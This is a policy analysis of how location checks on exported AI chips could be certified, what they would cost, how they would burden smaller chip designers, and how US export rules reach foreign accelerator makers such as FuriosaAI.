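Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating almost any kind of computing product. Its most useful idea for AI chips is the protection profile, a document that lists the threats a type of product must resist and the requirements it must meet, without prescribing a design. A laboratory licensed by a national authority tests the product, and the authority certifies it.

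About 30 countries recognize one another's certificates, including the United States, Japan and South Korea but not China. They generally do so only for basic evaluations and for profiles the countries developed together. If they agreed on a profile for location checks, a Korean laboratory could test a Korean chip and BIS could accept the result.

A profile for general-purpose computers already exists and, according to sec-certs, draws on NIST's guidelines for protecting the firmware that starts a machine. It would be a reasonable starting point for a GPU server, but a location profile would also need requirements for timing and for resisting an owner who wants to cheat.

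The time and cost depend mostly on how thorough the laboratory's evaluation is. A basic evaluation can take a few months, while a thorough one can take well over a year and cost several hundred thousand dollars.

Even a thorough evaluation can miss a serious flaw. In 2017, researchers showed that widely used security chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak keys for years, although the chips were certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. Many companies had built the same certified component into their products, so one mistake affected all of them. A security core shared by every AI chip vendor would carry the same risk.

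### Payment terminals

Card payment terminals in shops are a closer match for the dishonest-owner problem, because a criminal may have a terminal for weeks. The major card companies set the requirements through a joint council, and council-recognized laboratories test the terminals. A terminal must erase its keys if someone tries to open it.

The laboratories score each attack they can think of by the time, skill and equipment it would take, and the terminal passes only if every attack scores above a set minimum. Very different designs can therefore meet the same standard. The laboratories also score the effort of working out an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. This matters for AI chips because a smuggler may want to defeat thousands of them. Testing normally takes months.

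These certificates have also failed. In 2008, University of Cambridge researchers defeated the tamper protection on two certified terminals widely used in Britain. Ansari also concludes from terminals and smart cards that resisting physical attacks takes chip area, power and design effort that many proposals for AI chips don't account for.

### The Open Compute Project's reviews

The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program, which began in 2023, reviews the firmware and hardware of data-center devices. The vendor hires an approved reviewer, who starts by writing or checking a description of the likely attackers. Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe three scopes of review. The first covers flaws in individual components, the second covers interactions between components, and the third covers physical attacks. In one review, they found unclear boundaries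 between a device's main system and its new protected environment, which could have let one compromise the other.

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail. The reviewer publishes a short report only if the vendor asks for one, but a vendor can't claim the program's endorsement unless the report is published. Microsoft says data-center operators can use these reports to decide whether a device is suitable. They are less useful to a regulator, who would see mostly the reports that vendors were happy to publish. The reviewers also have weaker standing than a FIPS laboratory, since the Open Compute Project planned to approve them based on a self-assessment.

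In January 2026 the project added S.O.L.I.D., a list of requirements that reviewers can check devices against. According to *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, a Semiconductor Engineering article promoting one reviewer's services, accelerators need a root of trust that resists physical attacks. They must also report their firmware measurements through version 1.5 or later of SPDM, the shared attestation protocol, and prevent rollback to older firmware. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway. That flexibility helps vendors with unusual designs, but it makes different vendors' results harder to compare.

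The cost depends on how many of the three scopes a vendor pays for. The program suits firmware that changes often, because the reviewer can limit each review to what is new in that release.

### A sample profile for location checks

A profile for AI chips could take its format from Common Criteria, its attack scoring from payment terminal standards, and its update reviews from the Open Compute Project. The numbers below are illustrative.

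| Part of the profile | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Claim | At the time of the check, the chip that signed the reply was no farther from the landmark than the reply time allows |
| Attacker | The chip's owner, who controls the server and network, can open the hardware and has $1 million to spend |
| Keys | The chip creates its own secret, nobody else has a copy, and breaking one chip doesn't make the next much cheaper to break |
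| Wrong passes | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to pass from outside the permitted distance |
| False alarms | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest chips a day, after repeated checks |
| Updates | The chip accepts only signed firmware and reports its version; a laboratory reviews changes to the location code |
| Test | The certifier chooses the laboratory, which buys its samples through normal sales channels and publishes a summary |

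A laboratory would need about 3,000 cheating attempts in a row to fail before it could be 95 percent confident that the check wrongly passes fewer than 1 in 1,000. It could automate the attempts, but they would show only how the check performs against the kinds of cheating the laboratory tried, not against new kinds, so the profile would still need attack scoring.

The laboratory would also have to measure how quickly each chip model can sign a reply. If a vendor says signing takes 3 milliseconds, the verifier will subtract 3 milliseconds before calculating the distance. If the chip can sign in 1 millisecond, an owner could use the other 2 to make it appear about 200 kilometers closer than it is.

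The three systems below could all meet the profile, but the certifier would have to define the unit differently for each.

#### A GPU server

The certified unit should be the individual GPU, including its security processor and firmware. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and an owner can remove one and sell it. If the certificate covered the whole server, the other seven could keep the server's reports looking normal. The server's main processor and network card would stay outside the certified unit. A dishonest owner could use them to delay or block a reply, but not to forge one.

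#### A TPU pod

Google connects as many as 9,216 of its TPU v7 chips into a single system called a pod. Each chip should again be certified individually. Certifying the pod as one unit would be simpler, but a pod could lose hundreds of chips and still answer. The pod's management software could collect the replies and send them together, as long as each chip signed its own.

Timing is harder to certify than the signature because a TPU communicates through a host computer, which adds a delay. The certificate should therefore name the host configurations the laboratory tested. If a customer used a different one, the chip's signature would still be valid, but the distance estimate might not be.

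#### A wafer-scale system

For Cerebras, the laboratory should test the complete machine, including the wafer, its security controller and a sealed enclosure around both. A smuggler has little reason to remove the wafer because it needs specially built power and cooling. But if the controller sits beside the wafer, the laboratory must check that the controller stops responding when someone separates them.

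Physical testing would be much more expensive. A laboratory can afford to destroy several $30,000 GPUs, but a wafer-scale system costs millions of dollars. Cerebras could supply the controller and enclosure with a defective wafer inside, which would be enough to test most of the physical protection. The laboratory would then need to run the timing tests on a working system without damaging it.

Sampling rules would need adjusting too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests thoroughly testing about one device in every thousand. This gives a 63 percent chance of testing at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, but only about a 10 percent chance if there are 100. A company that sold 300 wafer-scale systems a year might have none tested, so the profile should set a minimum number for each model as well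 as a percentage.

### Who could certify

NIST has the most relevant experience because it already oversees laboratories that test chips. AI accelerators wouldn't add many cases. If eight designers each released three models a year, NIST would get 24 more submissions a year, compared with the 181 modules on its November list. The difficulty would be finding reviewers who understand timing, physical attacks and several very different accelerators.

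NIST also keeps its technical judgment separate from trade policy. Its *Archived Notices* include a 2018 policy of validating modules from any company in any country, though a certificate doesn't exempt a company from US purchasing bans. Products from Alibaba and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision were on NIST's list in November 2026. NIST could therefore certify a chip's location check without deciding whether anyone should be allowed to export the chip.

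That decision belongs to BIS, which has the legal power to make a certificate a condition of an export license. BIS isn't set up to evaluate chip security itself, but it already relies on independent laboratories to measure the speed of chips bound for China, and it could also have independent laboratories test location checks.

The Chip Security Act's one-year deadline for regulations would probably be too short to write a profile, approve laboratories and test every vendor. BIS could begin with temporary certificates based on a vendor's existing FIPS certificate and a simple timing test. NIST has issued two-year interim certificates since 2024 to reduce its backlog. NIST says they greatly sped up its work, while Lawlor says they didn't shorten the process much. Either way, BIS should give temporary certificates a firm end date, so that vendors have a reason to complete the full test.

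Private laboratories would do most of the testing under any of these arrangements. In both the FIPS and Open Compute Project programs, the vendor hires the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to avoid a reputation for being the strictest. The certifier could avoid this problem by collecting the fees itself and assigning laboratories at random. A vendor might object to giving its designs to a laboratory that also works for a competitor, so vendors should be able to reject a laboratory for a stated conflict of interest.

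An American certificate wouldn't be enough for an agreement with China. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They also expect many commercial designs to fall short, because chip companies are in a hurry and most customers can't judge security. They propose an international body that would set an interim standard based on existing technology and then develop a permanent one. It would have inspectors in the factories, and someone other than the manufacturer would test the security processors.

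Rival governments might not trust any single design, even one that many laboratories had approved. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs disagree. China and the United States could then each rely on their own processor without trusting the other's. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors, which is harder to check than a circuit design or software. Aarne and Petrie think the two sides might have to design the enclosure together.

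## Cost models and the burden on smaller chip companies

Checking where AI chips are costs very little compared with what the chips sell for, at least for a large fleet. The burden is heavier for startups, because much of the cost is the same whether a company sells 20,000 chips or 5 million. Governments could take on part of that cost by running the servers for location checks and letting small vendors rely on audits. Exempting small vendors would save them more money, but smugglers could then buy chips that nobody tracks.

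### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of ways to check the location of exported chips. It covers physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pinging, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner.

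The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pinging met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

Other research supports the concern about security. IAPS cites one team that faked GPS signals for about $200 and a researcher who fooled a network-based method for less than $120. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a dishonest owner could stage a video inspection or generate the video with AI.

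The CSET team then modeled what physical inspections and pinging would cost, and how many diverted chips each would probably find, in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pinging. The team still sees a use for inspections, especially in following up suspicious results, and recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

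Running 10 million scenarios is a good way to check that a result doesn't depend on one convenient set of assumptions. But the scenarios aren't observations of real smugglers, and a mistake in an assumption they all share would affect every result.

The amount of smuggling is one of the hardest things to know. Feldgoise points out that it matters a great deal whether 50 percent or 90 percent of it is still hidden. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000 in the first case and 1 million in the second. This uncertainty affects how many chips each method would find more than how the two methods rank, since more smuggling gives both methods more to find.

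The ranking depends more on how smugglers respond. If they learned to extract chips' keys cheaply, pinging would find far fewer diverted chips, while an inspector could still notice an empty rack. Location checks might also deter smuggling, but Feldgoise considers the size of that effect unknowable. Counting detected chips per dollar therefore leaves out what could be the largest benefit of either method.

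A simulation also can't show whether officials will do their part. Investigators from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reviewed BIS's checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong and found that BIS managers hadn't made sure the open checks had taken place. Likewise, an unanswered ping is useful only if someone follows it up.

### What servers and inspectors would cost

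IAPS has published two very different estimates of the cost of pinging. In a 2024 report, it estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, using several dozen servers at most. Each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year after that. At the top of those ranges, 36 servers would cost about $800,000 over three years, which leaves little of the $1 million for writing firmware or investigating alarms.

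A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each. Part of the difference probably comes from how accurate the system has to be. In the 2024 report's example, a single server in Osaka can distinguish a chip in Tokyo from one in Shanghai, because signals take about 4.7 milliseconds to reach it from Tokyo and about 24 from Shanghai.

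Locating a chip more precisely takes many more servers. A separate technical note from IAPS cites research that located devices to within about 100 kilometers using 80 servers in Europe, and a US study that achieved similar precision with 450. The note recommends the densest coverage near borders with restricted countries. Its approach would also require chip designers to add the protocol to their firmware and customers to let the pings through their firewalls.

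Physical inspections would also be cheap, by one estimate. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers hire private auditors accredited by BIS. For every million chips, about 70 inspections a month would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 a chip, which is about 0.005 percent of the purchase price.

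These figures imply that an inspection costs only about $3,000, which seems low if auditors have to travel abroad. But even at $10,000 an inspection, the cost would be $8.40 a chip each year.

The estimate depends more heavily on how many chips are at each site. If auditors make 70 inspections a month per million chips and choose sites in proportion to the number of chips there, a site with 7,000 chips has about a 95 percent chance of a visit within six months, but a site with 100 chips has a 4 percent chance. Auditors could visit small sites more often, but the cost per chip would rise quickly.

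By IAPS's figures, inspections could be cheaper than pinging for some fleets. At $2.50 a chip, inspecting a million chips would cost as much as running 100 servers, and inspecting 5 million as much as running 500. With the cheaper network from the 2024 report, the two methods would cost the same at about 130,000 chips if the full $1 million lasted three years.

CSET's scenarios never favored inspections, so CSET must have used different assumptions, perhaps more expensive inspections, cheaper servers or a larger fleet. Pings are also faster. They can expose a missing chip within days, while Grunewald's inspections could take six months. Avellar and Grunewald later called on-site inspections labor-intensive and costly, and suggested using pings to decide where to send inspectors. That is close to CSET's advice and seems right for a large vendor. Whether a startup should also begin with pings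 depends on who pays for the servers.

The government's cost estimate includes little about vendors' costs. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version a House committee passed in March would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, mostly for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees. It also concludes that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in a federal law on mandates. But that law doesn't count a condition of an export license as a mandate, so the conclusion covers the bill's demands for information and leaves out the cost of adding a location check to a chip. The estimate therefore doesn't rebut the trade associations' complaint that the requirements would cost too much.

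### Why size matters

Some costs depend on how many chips a vendor sells, and others on how many designs it has or how many places it sells to.

| Cost | What it mainly depends on | Can vendors share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the feature | Number of chip designs | Partly, by using an open design |
| Checking the design for errors before manufacture | Number of chip designs | Very little |
| Certification | Number of models and updates | Very little |
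| Servers for location checks | Area covered and accuracy | Almost entirely |
| Legal and compliance staff | Number of rules and countries | Partly, by hiring outside firms |
| Loading keys and testing replies | Number of chips | Very little |
| Inspections | Number and size of sites | Yes, where several vendors' chips are at one site |

Suppose a new feature costs a vendor $20 million in design, error checking, certification, servers and legal work. A startup that sells 20,000 chips has to recover $1,000 from each, while a vendor that sells 5 million needs only $4. If both companies charge $30,000 a chip, the feature adds 3.3 percent to the startup's price and about 0.01 percent to the larger vendor's. If the startup's chip sells for $5,000, the feature adds 20 percent.

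The burden depends heavily on the feature. A ping that uses a key already in the chip may need only new firmware. If that firmware cost $1 million, the startup in the example would pay $50 a chip. A secure meter needs new circuits and more testing, so it could cost much closer to the example's $20 million.

Startups also have to spend most of this money before they know how many chips they will sell. If the startup in the example sold 5,000 chips instead of 20,000, the cost per chip would rise to $4,000. Nvidia can be much more confident of selling enough chips to cover the cost of a new feature, and it can reuse much of the work in its next generation of chips.

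Audits avoid most of this problem because a small vendor has fewer chips to inspect. At Grunewald's average of $2.50 a chip, auditing 20,000 chips would cost $50,000 a year. If the chips were spread across 200 sites and an auditor visited each site twice a year at $3,000 a visit, the cost would be $1.2 million, or $60 a chip. That is still far less than $1,000, although it would recur every year. Under Grunewald's proposal the importer would hire the auditor, so the startup wouldn't pay directly, but its customers might expect a lower price in return.

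### Evidence from startups

There is little first-hand evidence about startups. The best comes from Cerebras, which filed to go public in 2026. *Risk Factors*, a section of its prospectus, reports revenue of $510 million in 2025. Cerebras lost $75.7 million that year by its preferred measure, which excludes stock-based pay and a change in the value of a financial contract.

A $20 million feature would have cost about 4 percent of Cerebras's revenue and increased that loss by about a quarter. It would have cost about 0.02 percent of the $102 billion that Nvidia earned from AI computing in the fiscal year to January 2025. Cerebras could probably afford the feature but would have less money to develop its next chip.

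Cerebras's prospectus lists legal and compliance among the many functions the company must expand as it grows. This is consistent with small vendors having fewer people to spare for new rules, but almost any fast-growing company would write something similar. The prospectus doesn't show how much a governance feature would cost or delay Cerebras.

Two related customers in the United Arab Emirates, the technology group G42 and the university MBZUAI, provided 86 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. Auditors might therefore be able to check most of the company's machines in a few visits. But the machines may not be in the customers' home country, and the Chip Security Act wouldn't cover any that G42 keeps in the United States.

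Cerebras relies on so few customers that their attitude to monitoring also matters a great deal. MBZUAI alone provided 62 percent of its revenue, about $316 million. Losing that business would hurt Cerebras far more than spending $20 million on engineering. Nvidia can more easily risk offending one buyer, especially while its chips are scarce.

Some of Cerebras's future machines may need no new feature. In March 2026 Cerebras signed preliminary terms for Amazon's cloud business to install its systems in Amazon's data centers. If Amazon sent some of them abroad, it could attest for them as it could for its Trainium chips. Cerebras also runs its own cloud service and could do the same for systems it operates abroad.

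Cerebras is a poor guide to the compliance costs of startups such as Tenstorrent, Etched and d-Matrix. Its machines are huge and expensive, so a few hundred can support a business. A startup that sold thousands of cheaper cards through resellers would have many more sites to audit and much less revenue from each. Commerce should ask startups for their costs when it studies mechanisms under the Act, because estimates based on Nvidia could be badly wrong.

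### Exemptions and later deadlines

The simplest way to help small vendors is to exempt any company that exports fewer than a certain number of chips. The law already has lighter rules for smaller companies in other areas. For example, Cerebras (2026) told investors that it qualified as an "emerging growth company", which lets it follow reduced reporting requirements. But reduced reporting mainly affects people who choose to invest in the company, whereas smugglers with no other connection to a vendor could exploit its untracked chips.

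An exemption based on the number of chips could also allow far more computing power than it appears to. Suppose the limit were 20,000 chips a year. That many H100s could perform about 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days at 30 percent of peak speed, around a tenth of what it took to train Grok 4. But 20,000 Cerebras wafers, each equal to about 13 H100s on a low estimate, could match the Grok 4 training run in the same time. Any limit should therefore be based on total processing performance, and it should combine companies with the same owner so that a vendor can't split itself up to qualify.

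A limit for each buyer can fail in a similar way. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, lists a BIS license exception as a major gap. The exception allowed each company in many countries to receive the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year. At that rate, about 130 shell companies could have received all 450,000 chips in the smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025. The exception set its limit by processing performance, so it avoided the problem with wafers, but it still depended on knowing which companies were really separate.

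A threshold could instead apply to each transaction, whoever made the chips. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025) describes a proposal that companies notify BIS when more than 100 items controlled under 4A090 change location or ownership abroad. This would exempt a university that bought a few servers, and it wouldn't give any vendor an advantage. But 4A090 covers whole computers, so 100 items could be 100 servers containing 800 GPUs. A smuggler could also stay under the threshold by making several smaller purchases, unless BIS added up the transactions over a year.

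Giving small vendors more time is safer than exempting them permanently, but chips sold before their later deadline could stay untracked for as long as they work. The March text of the Chip Security Act that Rehman quotes has one deadline for every covered product. Suppose Commerce gave startups an extra year, and one of them increased its sales by 75 percent annually, about as fast as Cerebras's revenue grew in 2025. After three more years, chips sold during the extra year would make up about 9 percent of those the startup had sold since the original deadline. Buyers who disliked monitoring would have a reason to order early, which could raise that share.

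Commerce could narrow this gap by requiring chips sold during the extra year to contain a signing key and accept signed updates. The startup could then add a location check through firmware once it was ready. A meter that needed its own circuits couldn't be added this way. For features like that, a deadline based on when a company finishes a design would avoid expensive late changes, but it would leave older designs on sale for longer.

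### Shared designs and public servers

An open design such as Caliptra can save a startup some of the work of building a root of trust, but the startup must still pay to connect it to its chip and check that the combination is secure. If sharing the design reduced the $20 million in the earlier example to $12 million, a startup making 20,000 chips would still pay $600 per chip. Some of the savings should go toward outside reviews and repairs of the shared design.

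Servers are easier to share because they can measure the delay in a reply from any vendor's chip. A startup running its own network of 100 servers would pay $2.5 million a year, or $125 for each of 20,000 chips. A public network would remove that cost, and every chip would still have to answer. It would also give BIS timing data that didn't come from the chips' vendor.

BIS could rent servers from cloud companies, as IAPS recommends, instead of building new data centers. The H100 demonstration that Transformer describes used Google's cloud. A startup may also be able to buy location verification privately. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a product for companies trying to detect smuggled chips. If BIS accepted outside services, it would have to test them, since a company competing for vendors' business might be tempted to report fewer suspicious chips.

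A public network of 100 to 500 servers would cost about 0.6 to 2.8 percent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. But the upper figure, $12.5 million a year, is about five times what the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to spend annually on carrying out the Chip Security Act. Congress would have to fund the network separately, or BIS could charge vendors based on the computing power they export.

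A single network shared by all vendors would be a valuable target. An attacker who took over enough servers could make smuggled chips from several vendors appear to be in permitted countries. BIS could reduce this risk by renting servers from several companies and using methods that tolerate some false measurements. Foreign customers might also object to their chips contacting servers run by the US government. Allied governments could run the servers in their own countries and share only the results of failed checks, but BIS would then have to trust them to report their own companies.

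## Designers in allied and third countries

No company outside the United States and China sells enough AI accelerators in 2026 to undermine a limit on training. But several make chips that meet the US definition of a controlled AI chip, and buyers who want to avoid monitoring could turn to them if only American vendors had to add governance features. US export rules already cover nearly all of these chips, because the factories that make them use American technology. Getting allied governments to adopt matching rules would probably take longer than relying on these rules. The Netherlands and Japan took most of a year to follow the US controls on chipmaking machines, and neither copied them in full.

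### Who designs accelerators

South Korea's designers are furthest along. FuriosaAI's RNGD inference chip went into mass production in January 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *FuriosaAI's $620M Bet* (2026). Samsung SDS and LG Group already use it, and FuriosaAI plans to ship 20,000 cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. Its rival Rebellions planned to begin shipping the Rebel100 in the second half of 2026, according to Wang's *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* (2026). Based on its specifications, the Rebel100 is about as fast as an H100.

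| Designer | Country | Main product | Foundry | Scale or stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI | South Korea | RNGD, for data centers | TSMC | 20,000 cards planned for 2026 |
| Rebellions | South Korea | Rebel100, for data centers | Samsung | First shipments planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | MN-Core 2, for data centers | TSMC | Mostly for its own computers and cloud service |
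| Graphcore | United Kingdom | IPU, for data centers | TSMC | Revenue of $2.7 million in 2022; SoftBank of Japan bought it in 2024 |
| VSORA | France | Jotunn8, for data centers | TSMC | Finished the design in 2025 |
| Axelera AI | Netherlands | Metis, for cameras and industrial machines | TSMC | On sale |
| Hailo | Israel | Small chips for cameras and cars | TSMC | On sale |

Much of Israel's and Taiwan's design work goes into American companies' chips. Annapurna Labs, an Israeli firm that Amazon bought in 2015, designs Amazon's Trainium, and an Israeli team designed Intel's Gaudi. In Taiwan, MediaTek works with Google on TPUs, while the startup Neuchips sells its own inference cards. A rule that binds Amazon, Intel and Google would therefore cover most of this work. India is further behind. Its AI company Krutrim announced an accelerator called Bodhi in 2024 but had nothing on the market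 a year later.

These companies are tiny compared with Nvidia. FuriosaAI's RNGD card has about a quarter of the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100. All the cards FuriosaAI plans to ship in 2026 and 2027 would equal about 15,500 H100s, or 7 percent of the number needed to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Korean startups also have little experience operating at scale, which makes it harder to win foreign customers, according to *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales* (Chiang, 2026).

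None of the ways to bind these designers would work on Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon.

### The foreign direct product rule

A chip can be subject to US export rules even if no American company designs, buys or ships it. The version of the rule for AI chips is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). It applies to foreign-made chips classified under 3A090, computers under 4A090, and related products with encryption functions. The product must also depend on American technology in at least one of two ways:

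- It is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software, which can include the programs engineers use to design chips.
- It comes from a plant outside the United States that is itself the direct product of such technology, or that has a "major component" that is.

The second condition covers almost every advanced chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment can be made outside the United States, as long as it is the direct product of the listed US technology. TSMC and Samsung depend on machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

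BIS extended the rule in January 2025 to chips going anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this worldwide scope when it withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

A chip can be subject to US export rules without needing a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* directs exporters to determine separately whether they need one, based on the product, destination, user and use.

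#### A Korean chip made in Taiwan

FuriosaAI's RNGD does 512 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,096, below the main threshold of 4,800. But its die is about 653 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 6.3, above the 5.92 that puts a data-center chip under 3A090.a. If the die were 6 percent larger, the chip would fall under 3A090.b instead. The foreign direct product rule covers chips in both categories.

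TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan with American equipment, so it meets the technology condition too. It is therefore subject to US rules from the start, even though a Korean company designed it and a Taiwanese one made it. Under the November rule, the need for a license would depend on the sale:

| Transaction | License needed? |
|---|---|
| TSMC ships finished chips to FuriosaAI in South Korea | No |
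| FuriosaAI sells cards to LG for a data center in Seoul | No |
| FuriosaAI sells cards to a German cloud company in Germany | No |
| FuriosaAI sells cards to a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes |
| FuriosaAI sells cards to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany | Yes |
| FuriosaAI sells cards to a Korean data center, knowing that it will rent more than about 2,900 of them to Chinese companies | Yes |

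BIS could make a location check a condition of the licenses in the last three cases, and it could also attach conditions to license exceptions. For example, one exception that BIS kept in November lets private companies move controlled chips for manufacturing and storage if they account for the chips entering and leaving each facility and update those records at least every six months.

The first three sales involve no license to which BIS could attach a condition. The June text of the Chip Security Act might fill that gap, because it covers re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Read literally, it could require FuriosaAI to have an approved mechanism before selling a Korean-designed chip to another Korean company in Seoul.

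FuriosaAI would find such a requirement hard to defy. It needs TSMC, which has to follow the foundry rule set by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and it is developing its next chip with Broadcom, an American company. BIS has less power over a buyer in Seoul who turns off a location check, but it can pressure governments. In the November rule, it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. Those threats concern Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and BIS has made no such threat over governance features.

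### How allies followed the US on chipmaking machines

An allied government could impose the same duty itself, but what it could regulate depends on which parts of the supply chain it has. Liu and Turobov link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine elements of the chain but find only one on Swiss territory, so a Swiss rule on factories would achieve little. South Korea could regulate the designer of the RNGD chip, and Taiwan could regulate the foundry that makes it.

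The closest precedent is the alignment of export controls on chipmaking machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced machines to China, but ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan could still sell many of theirs. The three governments reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023, and Japan and the Netherlands each announced controls in March.

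| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | July 23, 2023 | September 1, 2023 |
| Target | China | Exports to all countries, with simpler licensing for 42 | Exports outside the European Union |
| Coverage | Machines, parts, and Americans' work for advanced Chinese factories | 23 types of equipment | A shorter list, mainly lithography and deposition machines |

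Japan's controls took effect about nine and a half months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls nearly 11 months after. Even then, ASML could ship some of the newly controlled machines until the end of 2023 under licenses it already had. Chinese customers used the delay to stock up, and their share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, although some of those machines were older models that the Dutch rule didn't cover.

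The governments also disagreed about those older models. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some of them if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024, again almost a year later. Servicing, which the MATCH Act would restrict, is still in dispute.

The United States has also rewarded allies that adopt similar export controls. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking machines, but it exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempted. A few months earlier, BIS had created a license exception called "implemented export controls", which lets some sensitive products, such as quantum computers, go without a license to countries that have adopted equivalent controls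 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*).

Export limits on quantum computers are the best case for optimism about allied cooperation. Several allies, including Britain, France, Spain and Canada, adopted very similar limits before the United States published its own. But hardly anyone was selling quantum computers to China, so the limits blocked few sales. A country with no accelerator industry might also have little to lose from location checks. South Korea has more to lose, and the investment arm of its state-owned development bank took part in chip designer FuriosaAI's $620 million funding round in October 2026.

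Imposing terms on allies without their agreement has gone badly. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 allies and partners easy access to American chips and limited access for most other countries, including some NATO members. Allies, partners and the industry protested, and BIS never enforced the rule.

The closest allies would probably take about a year to adopt matching rules after a US law passed, and their versions would probably omit some of its requirements. The one-year estimate may be optimistic, because the 2023 controls only stopped certain sales. No ally has yet required a company to build a monitoring feature into chips it sells at home, and a chip designer would need time after the law passed to add one.

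### Easier access as an incentive

Instead of compelling foreign designers and buyers, the United States could offer them something in return. The obvious vehicle is its program for promoting exports of complete AI systems. Commerce received 78 applications from groups of companies, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). By November 19 it had chosen 33 groups, whose exports get priority reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence".)

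The American AI Exports Program's rules don't require chips to have location checks, meters or licenses. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) calls for each consortium to offer hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Applicants must describe their cybersecurity measures and how they will comply with export controls. Commerce also considers the risk of diversion, so a consortium that volunteered location checks might improve its chances. But the only numerical test for hardware is that at least 51 percent of its value should come from the United States, and Commerce can waive that.

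The program offers little to foreign designers. A foreign company can join a group, but it can be the main hardware supplier only if Commerce makes an exception, and then only in its home country. With an exception, FuriosaAI could be the main hardware supplier in a package for South Korea, where it needs the least help, but not in one for Britain or Malaysia. Commerce expects to publish separate rules for groups that form around a particular foreign project. Those rules could give priority to packages with location checks and let a Korean chip qualify on the same terms as an American one.

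A faster license review is an incentive only where exporters need a license. It wouldn't persuade a German buyer, who can already get the chips without a license, but it could persuade a Malaysian buyer who might otherwise wait months. This suits the goal of preventing smuggling, because BIS requires licenses mostly for countries where it fears diversion.

Agreements between governments may offer more. According to Covington, in July 2026 BIS let certain parties in the United Arab Emirates receive advanced chips without individual licenses and promised other applicants decisions within 30 days. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a November agreement to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars. A buyer on that scale has a strong reason to accept location checks if the alternative is waiting for licenses.

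### Sovereignty, privacy and who runs the servers

FuriosaAI's sale to LG shows why allies might object on sovereignty grounds. The chip, the seller, the buyer and the data center would all be Korean, yet an American agency would decide what the chip had to report. South Korea could avoid this by passing its own law and having its own laboratories test the chips, if BIS accepted the results. BIS would lose some control, but it would gain inspectors who can legally enter a Korean data center.

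Data protection law is a smaller obstacle if the system collects very little. European law protects information about identifiable people, and a chip's serial number and reply time usually reveal nothing about a person. Where the law requires records to stay in the country, a local server could hold them.

Fear of American surveillance is harder to allay while an American company or agency holds the records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data that American companies store abroad, so moving Nvidia's records to Frankfurt wouldn't protect them from such demands. Foreign buyers also can't easily confirm that a chip sends only what its vendor says it sends.

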